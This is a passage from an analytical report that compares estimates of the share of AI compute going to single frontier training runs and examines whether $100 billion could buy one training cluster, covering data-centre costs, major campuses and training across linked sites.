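Kumar and Manning based the 40% for released models on Dean's table. This is a weak point because Dean's figure is a guess about one company and includes runs that led to no release, while Kumar and Manning apply it only to released models, across the whole world. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took about 7% of all compute spending.

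### GATE's 90%

Kumar and Manning also tried a very different split, taken from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of how AI might automate work. They report that *GATE* allocates 90% of compute to training in 2024 and 2025 and 70% from 2026 to 2028. These shares raise their median count of models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 from 165 to 221. However, they print identical results for an unrelated scenario, so one of the two tables is probably a mistake.

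In GATE, an imaginary planner controls the world economy and decides how much compute to use for training AI and how much for running it. More training lets AI do a wider range of tasks, and more compute for running it provides more AI workers for those tasks. The planner chooses the split that does the most for people's consumption over the long run. The percentages therefore come from an optimisation, not from any company's records. Epoch AI cautions that GATE's outputs depend on the model's assumptions and aren't Epoch's forecasts.

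One of those assumptions is that, within limits, using 100 times as much compute for inference can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Under the simpler rule described earlier for dividing compute between the two, this would give training two-thirds of the total, close to GATE's later 70%. The planner probably starts with a higher share because the benefits of training last for years.

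GATE makes an even stronger assumption about the largest run. Its size grows by whatever the planner spends on training:

growth in the largest run = compute assigned to training

In effect, GATE assumes that the whole world trains one model in a run that never ends. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is false but argues that it makes little difference, because a few runs use most training compute and recent compute exceeds all earlier compute combined. If training compute quadruples each year, the latest year accounts for 75% of the total so far. This is a good reason to treat training as continuous when studying long-run growth, but it doesn't justify using GATE to estimate the size of an actual run.

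By default, GATE starts in 2025 with a largest run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about 10²⁸ FLOP a year of available compute, so the run uses 0.5% of a year's supply. If the share rose to 90%, the largest run would grow about 180-fold in a year, whereas actual training runs have grown four- or fivefold a year.

Kumar and Manning suggest that GATE's training share may include experiments, which would explain part of the difference from Dean. GATE divides compute only between training and inference, so it has no separate category for experiments. Adding experiments, synthetic data and research agents to Dean's 40% for training in 2026 gives 70%, the same as GATE's figure for that year.

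### Epoch AI's model counts

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) addresses the same question as Kumar and Manning but works in the opposite direction. It first projects the price of the cluster for the largest run, then adds smaller models based on how training compute has varied between models since 2010. Its three scenarios cover the range Epoch considers plausible for 2030.

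| Scenario | Largest cluster | New models near the largest | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

A model counts as near the largest if it uses more than a tenth of the largest model's compute. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints and only one or two developers keep paying for clusters of the largest size. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon, and many companies build frontier models.

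In Epoch AI's median scenario, training all the models takes about five times as much compute as the largest run. This implies a largest model share of about 20%, which is well within Kumar and Manning's range. Epoch AI didn't have to choose this share.

This ratio limited the largest run. When Epoch AI added up the electricity for all the models in an early version, the total for 2030 was too high. It therefore cut the price of the largest cluster from about $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one to the prices in the table.

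The revised median scenario still needs about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, half of the roughly 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects AI data centres to have worldwide. Epoch AI considers this feasible and cites the argument for an even split between training and inference. But that argument is about training in a broad sense, whereas the 50 gigawatts are only for the runs behind notable models. If R&D got half of the world's AI power and final runs took 10% to 23% of that half, as Denain and Wu found at three companies, final runs would have 5 to 12 gigawatts.

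The largest run would use a tenth of the world's AI compute for the year, because it takes a fifth of the half that goes to training. A developer with a third of the world's compute would have to use 30% of its own compute for the year on that run. A developer with 15%, the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI at the end of 2025, would have to use two-thirds.

### Which disagreements are real

The table compares each projection with the 6% to 10% of OpenAI's annual compute that GPT-4.5 took in 2024.

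| Projection | Share | Denominator | Evidence | Conflict with 6–10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 80% | One company's chips during the run | Expected balance of training and inference | Yes: 28% of a year's compute if the run lasts 4.2 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2.5%, rising | The world's chips during the run | Estimates of run size and world capacity | No: different denominator |
| Dean | 40%, falling to 20% | One company's compute for the period | Best guess, partly from OpenAI's cluster size | Yes, because one model gets all of it |
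| Kumar and Manning | 5–50% | Training of all released models that year | Database of notable models | No: different denominator |
| *GATE* | 90%, falling to 70% | The world's compute | Optimisation by an imaginary planner | Yes, if read as the size of one run |
| Epoch AI's model counts | about 20% (implied) | Training of all notable models that year | Past spread of model sizes | Only through the power it requires |

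Dean's 40% and Kumar and Manning's 10% for 2024 can both be right, because Dean's is a share of a company's compute and Kumar and Manning's is a share of the industry's training compute. The sources disagree about how much of the compute a company counts as training goes into one model. Dean and Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assume that nearly all of it can, while the OpenAI estimate suggests that very little does.

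Dean and GATE also disagree about whether R&D's share will rise or fall, however it is defined. In Dean's table, training runs and experiments together rise from 44% of compute in 2024 to 55% in late 2027, or from 65% to 83% including synthetic data and research agents, while GATE's training share falls. GATE's planner benefits from AI only when models do work in the wider economy, so it has to run them on a large scale. OpenBrain expects to gain more by keeping its best models for its own research.

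## Whether $100 billion could become one training cluster

A $100 billion budget could mean capital spending or a year's compute spending, and the second gives a developer far more hardware. As capital spending, $100 billion buys 2 to 3 gigawatts of data centres. As compute spending, at the $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt that Amodei assumed, it rents 7 to 10 gigawatts for a year. Building that much capacity would cost about $250 billion to $380 billion, which the owner can recover over several years of rent. To have a $100 billion training cluster, a developer would have to give one run all the chips it bought with the capital budget, but only between a quarter and two-fifths of the chips it rented with the compute budget.

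### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion. IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of the cost, and land, buildings and utility works account for the other $12 billion. The cost is about $30 billion per gigawatt of a site's total power, which includes cooling.

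A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. A site needs about 1.14 gigawatts of IT power for each gigawatt of servers, so that estimate equals $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the cost has hardly changed since.

Other estimates are mostly higher. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure was based on later chips. In *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) assume that one of Nvidia's Rubin chips costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3 kilowatts. At that rate, a gigawatt powers about 333,000 chips, which cost $27 billion. They assume another $15 billion for the data centre and $3 billion for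 new power supply.

| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | What $100 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | $35 billion | 2.9 GW |
| Epoch AI | $38 billion | 2.6 GW |
| Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions | about $45 billion | 2.2 GW |
| Nvidia | $50–60 billion | 1.7–2.0 GW |

Dylan Patel puts servers and networking alone at $40 billion to $50 billion, which would bring the total into Nvidia's range. The calculations below use $38 billion unless otherwise stated.

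### How much hardware one run would occupy

The purchase cost of the cluster used for one run is the price of the developer's hardware multiplied by the peak chip share. The table uses shares from earlier cases. The third column assumes the developer has only the chips it bought with the $100 billion.

| Peak chip share | Case | $100 billion of capital spending | $100 billion a year of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
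| 10% | Mythos pre-training (at most) | $10 billion | $25–38 billion |
| 14% | GPT-6 Astra | $14 billion | $35–53 billion |
| 40% | GPT-4.5 at its start | $40 billion | $101–152 billion |
| 80% | Grok 4 (possible peak) | $80 billion | $203–304 billion |

A developer can also start from what it is willing to spend on the run. Suppose it spends $10 billion of its $100 billion in yearly compute on a run that lasts six months:

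$10 billion ÷ (0.5 years × $10 billion per gigawatt-year) = 2 gigawatts

At $15 billion per gigawatt-year, the same money rents 1.3 gigawatts. Either way, the run uses 10% of the year's compute spending and 20% of the chips. Buying the hardware would cost $51 billion to $76 billion, or $100 billion for the 2-gigawatt cluster at Nvidia's lower figure. A "$100 billion training cluster" could therefore be used for a run that costs a tenth as much.

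Ten per cent is a plausible but generous share for one model. Patel estimates that developers use 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing the models they release and 40% for inference. Development would then take a sixth of R&D compute, which is in the middle of the range that Denain and Wu found for final runs. But that 10% would have to cover every final run that year, so spending the full $10 billion on one model would leave nothing for smaller ones.

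The share of chips a run needs depends on its length as much as its cost. Spending the $10 billion in two months would take 60% of the developer's chips, or 4 to 6 gigawatts, which is all the chips Patel's breakdown assigns to R&D. Spending it over 8.6 months, the longest sensible run by the earlier calculation, would take only 14% of the chips.

The six-month run would cost the cluster's owner $5.7 billion to $8.5 billion. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* estimates that a large American cloud company spends $8.5 billion a year to own and operate a gigawatt of datacenter capacity. About $7.8 billion of this recovers the price of the servers and buildings over their working lives, with a return on capital, and most of the rest pays for electricity.

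A developer that needs chips at short notice could get a much smaller cluster for its money. Patel says SpaceX can charge $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year because it built its capacity before finding a tenant. At those prices, $10 billion rents only 0.5 to 0.8 gigawatts for six months, on hardware that would cost $19 billion to $30 billion to buy. Patel expects most compute to stay below $20 million per megawatt through the end of 2027 because most builders need a signed customer before they can borrow.

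### Why the money doesn't produce one cluster

Some of a year's capital spending pays for capacity that opens later. Patel points out that a company has to build next year's data centres this year and order turbines even earlier. Suppose a developer pays for buildings a year before it fills them with servers, and the capacity it opens grows 50% each year. For every gigawatt it opens, it spends $26 billion on servers and $18 billion on next year's buildings, so $100 billion opens 2.3 gigawatts instead of 2.6. If the capacity it opens tripled each year, the same budget would open only 1.6 gigawatts.

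Companies often announce total spending across several years and sites. For example, OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate programme covers seven US sites that could be finished by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. That averages about $71 billion per site. Plans can also shrink. OpenAI, for instance, pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, Texas.

Even a single campus opens in stages. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first of its eight buildings to September 2025 and the last two to November 2026. Given those dates, if OpenAI had left each building idle until it could start a run on all eight, the idle capacity would have added up to 322 megawatt-years. At Amodei's prices, that capacity would have been worth $3.2 billion to $4.8 billion, more than the $2.8 billion to $4.1 billion cost of a four-month run on the whole campus.

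Developers put chips to work as they arrive, so a large run has to either start on part of the site or displace other work later. Astra's run may have started on part of the Abilene site. Only two buildings there were running until about May 2026, and they held roughly 100,000 Blackwell chips, close to the number OpenAI gave for Astra's training. If the run filled both buildings, it used 206 megawatts of IT power and hardware that cost $7.8 billion, a quarter of the price of the completed campus. Renting that capacity for four months would cost $0.7 billion to $1.0 billion.

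Long construction times also mean developers choose a site before they know what the run will need. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lead time of one to two years for a $3 billion data centre and two to three years for projects costing $10 billion to $30 billion. Lee and Greenbaum warn that some data centres designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips. Replacing the servers may therefore not be enough to turn an existing site into a newer training cluster.

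Anthropic's hardware is also split among different kinds of chips. It uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips in Indiana and Nvidia chips at Colossus, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists another 125,600 of Google's TPUs at Lake Mariner, a site that cost $8.0 billion. A pre-training run across all three would need software for each kind of chip, and the faster chips would have to wait unless engineers balanced the work carefully.

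Chips of different ages can cause a similar problem within one campus. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that nine buildings due in 2028 will contain 80% of the site's computing power but account for only two-thirds of its total cost, because their chips will do about twice as much work per watt as those in the first two buildings. A training run that used only the nine newer buildings would give up little computing power, and the older chips could serve customers or run experiments.

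### The largest campuses

Most of the current power figures come from Epoch AI's *Data centers*. The costs of Colossus 2 and Meta's Prometheus are calculated at $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Campus | Users | IT power | Capital cost | Projected size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | about $47 billion | 1,531 MW, $58 billion (2027) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion | 1,925 MW, $72.9 billion (2028) |
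| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | $31.2 billion | same |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | about $26 billion | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 MW | $24.1 billion | same |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 369 MW | $14.0 billion | 2,263 MW, $85.7 billion (2028) |

No campus in the table has cost even $50 billion so far, and none is projected to reach $100 billion. Fairwater Wisconsin comes closest. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected it to cost more than $100 billion and be complete by September 2027, but Epoch AI has since lowered its cost estimate and moved the expected completion to 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the next two largest plans not in the table, OpenAI's in New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion, at 1,750 and 1,632 megawatts. They would cost about $67 billion and $62 billion.

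Fairwater Wisconsin could still cost more than $100 billion, because these estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI expects a typical estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Applying that factor to the projected cost gives a range of $61 billion to $120 billion, not counting any change in plans.

Colossus 2 would be almost large enough for the 1.3-gigawatt version of the $10 billion run if its three users stopped all their other work there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Cursor and Anthropic as users alongside the owner, so the campus's $47 billion cost is not the cost of a single developer's training cluster. New Carlisle has only one user, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that it had 626 megawatts at the end of 2025, more than three times what Patel said Mythos used for pre-training. The 2-gigawatt version of the run would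 fit only at Fairwater Wisconsin, and not before 2028.

### Training across linked sites

A developer could get around the limits of one campus by linking several. Each site would process its own part of the data and exchange results with the others at every update, as Google's pods did for Gemini 2.5. Nvidia tested the method in 2025 with a 340-billion-parameter model and two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

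Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger network that would split a 10-gigawatt training run among 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, making 1.8 million updates in 100 days, or one every 4.8 seconds.

At two bytes per parameter, each exchange takes about 0.19 seconds on links that carry 6 million gigabits per second, and the distance adds 0.024 seconds. Training would therefore take at most 5% longer, even if the chips did no useful work during the exchange. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for the buildings and servers, so the cost of fibre would not prevent a developer from spending $100 billion on one cluster.

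Microsoft has designed its Fairwater sites to work as a network that supports a single training job, according to Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. If Fairwater Wisconsin reaches its projected size and Fairwater Atlanta matches the estimate in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, the two campuses would total 2.9 gigawatts and $110 billion. A training run that used both campuses in full in 2028 would have a cluster worth more than $100 billion, though neither campus would be worth that much alone.

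However, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also describes the network as a way to divide pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation among sites. Dividing the work this way makes full use of the chips without combining them in one run. Microsoft doesn't appear to have disclosed a pre-training run that used most of both campuses.

Public experiments don't settle whether a large run would work as well across several sites as at one. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a small model on three supercomputers with different hardware. After 20,000 updates, the model reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained at one site (lower is better). But the three sites exchanged results only occasionally because their connections were slow. Dedicated fibre lets sites exchange results after every update, so this result is weak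 evidence about Fairwater.

Reinforcement learning is easier than pre-training to spread across data centres. In tests of *TensorHub* (2026), a system for distributing new weights, chips generating rollouts in a second data centre waited 7.8 seconds for each transfer without the system. With it, only the first group of chips waited for the long-distance transfer, which took 2.5 seconds, and the others copied the weights locally in 0.45 seconds. A run with a large amount of reinforcement learning could therefore use hardware at several sites even if its pre-training stayed at one.

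Patel says the difficulty of training across several sites is one reason Anthropic used so few of its chips to pre-train Mythos. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the engineering but also expects developers to prefer single campuses. The extra network links can fail, each site needs its own permits, and a future training method might require more communication than long-distance fibre can carry. A company would accept these drawbacks mainly if it couldn't get enough power in one place.

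### The case for putting most of the money into one cluster

A developer could put far more of its capital spending into one cluster than most of these cases suggest. To build the best training system, it would buy many chips of the same generation at once. If a major generation lasts two years, the developer could spend two years of its capital budget on one system. At $100 billion a year, that would buy a $200 billion cluster with more than 5 gigawatts of power capacity. The developer wouldn't have to recover the whole price from one model, because it could use the chips to serve customers after the training run.

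This depends on the chips remaining useful for several years. Lee and Greenbaum report that Nvidia's older A100s and H100s still rent at prices that suggest working lives of at least five to six years, although the current compute shortage may be inflating those prices. They expect older chips to move to less demanding work, including some inference and synthetic data generation.

xAI did something close to this. The 200,000 chips it used for Grok 4 cost about $7 billion and absorbed nearly everything it had spent on Colossus until early 2025. Anthropic now rents Colossus 1, which cost an estimated $12.9 billion including later additions, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*. But xAI was starting almost from nothing, so one purchase could make up most of its fleet, and it had few customers waiting for the chips.

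If a developer already has a large fleet, the share of its chips that two years of spending buys depends on how fast its spending grows. If it spends the same amount every year and its hardware lasts five years, the last two years of purchases make up 40% of the fleet by price, which matches GPT-4.5's share when its run began. If spending doubles every year, they make up 77%, which is close to the highest share Grok 4 may have reached and far above the shares of Astra and Mythos. The case for one giant cluster is therefore weakest when spending is growing fast, as it is now.

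Astra's cluster cost far less than two years of spending. OpenAI's capacity grew by 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, which at Epoch AI's prices cost $39 billion to $49 billion, depending on whether OpenAI's figure includes cooling. The two buildings that Astra may have filled cost $7.8 billion, between a sixth and a fifth of the cost of that year's growth. Developers may also have less time to build a uniform cluster, because Nvidia now introduces a new architecture every year, according to Lee and Greenbaum.

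Training on a cluster before using it to serve customers is also more expensive because the developer gives up sales. Patel put Anthropic's peak revenue at $50 million per megawatt. At that rate, a developer that kept 2 gigawatts for training for six months would give up $50 billion in sales if customers were ready to use all that capacity, five times the rent for the $10 billion run. A company with spare chips would give up much less.

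Larger clusters may still be coming. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected from current trends that the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, ten times Astra's estimated 250,000. At Abilene's prices, that hardware would cost $77 billion. OpenAI reportedly plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor, roughly the number now at Abilene. Its next large run could therefore use the whole campus, a cluster that would cost about $31 billion to buy.
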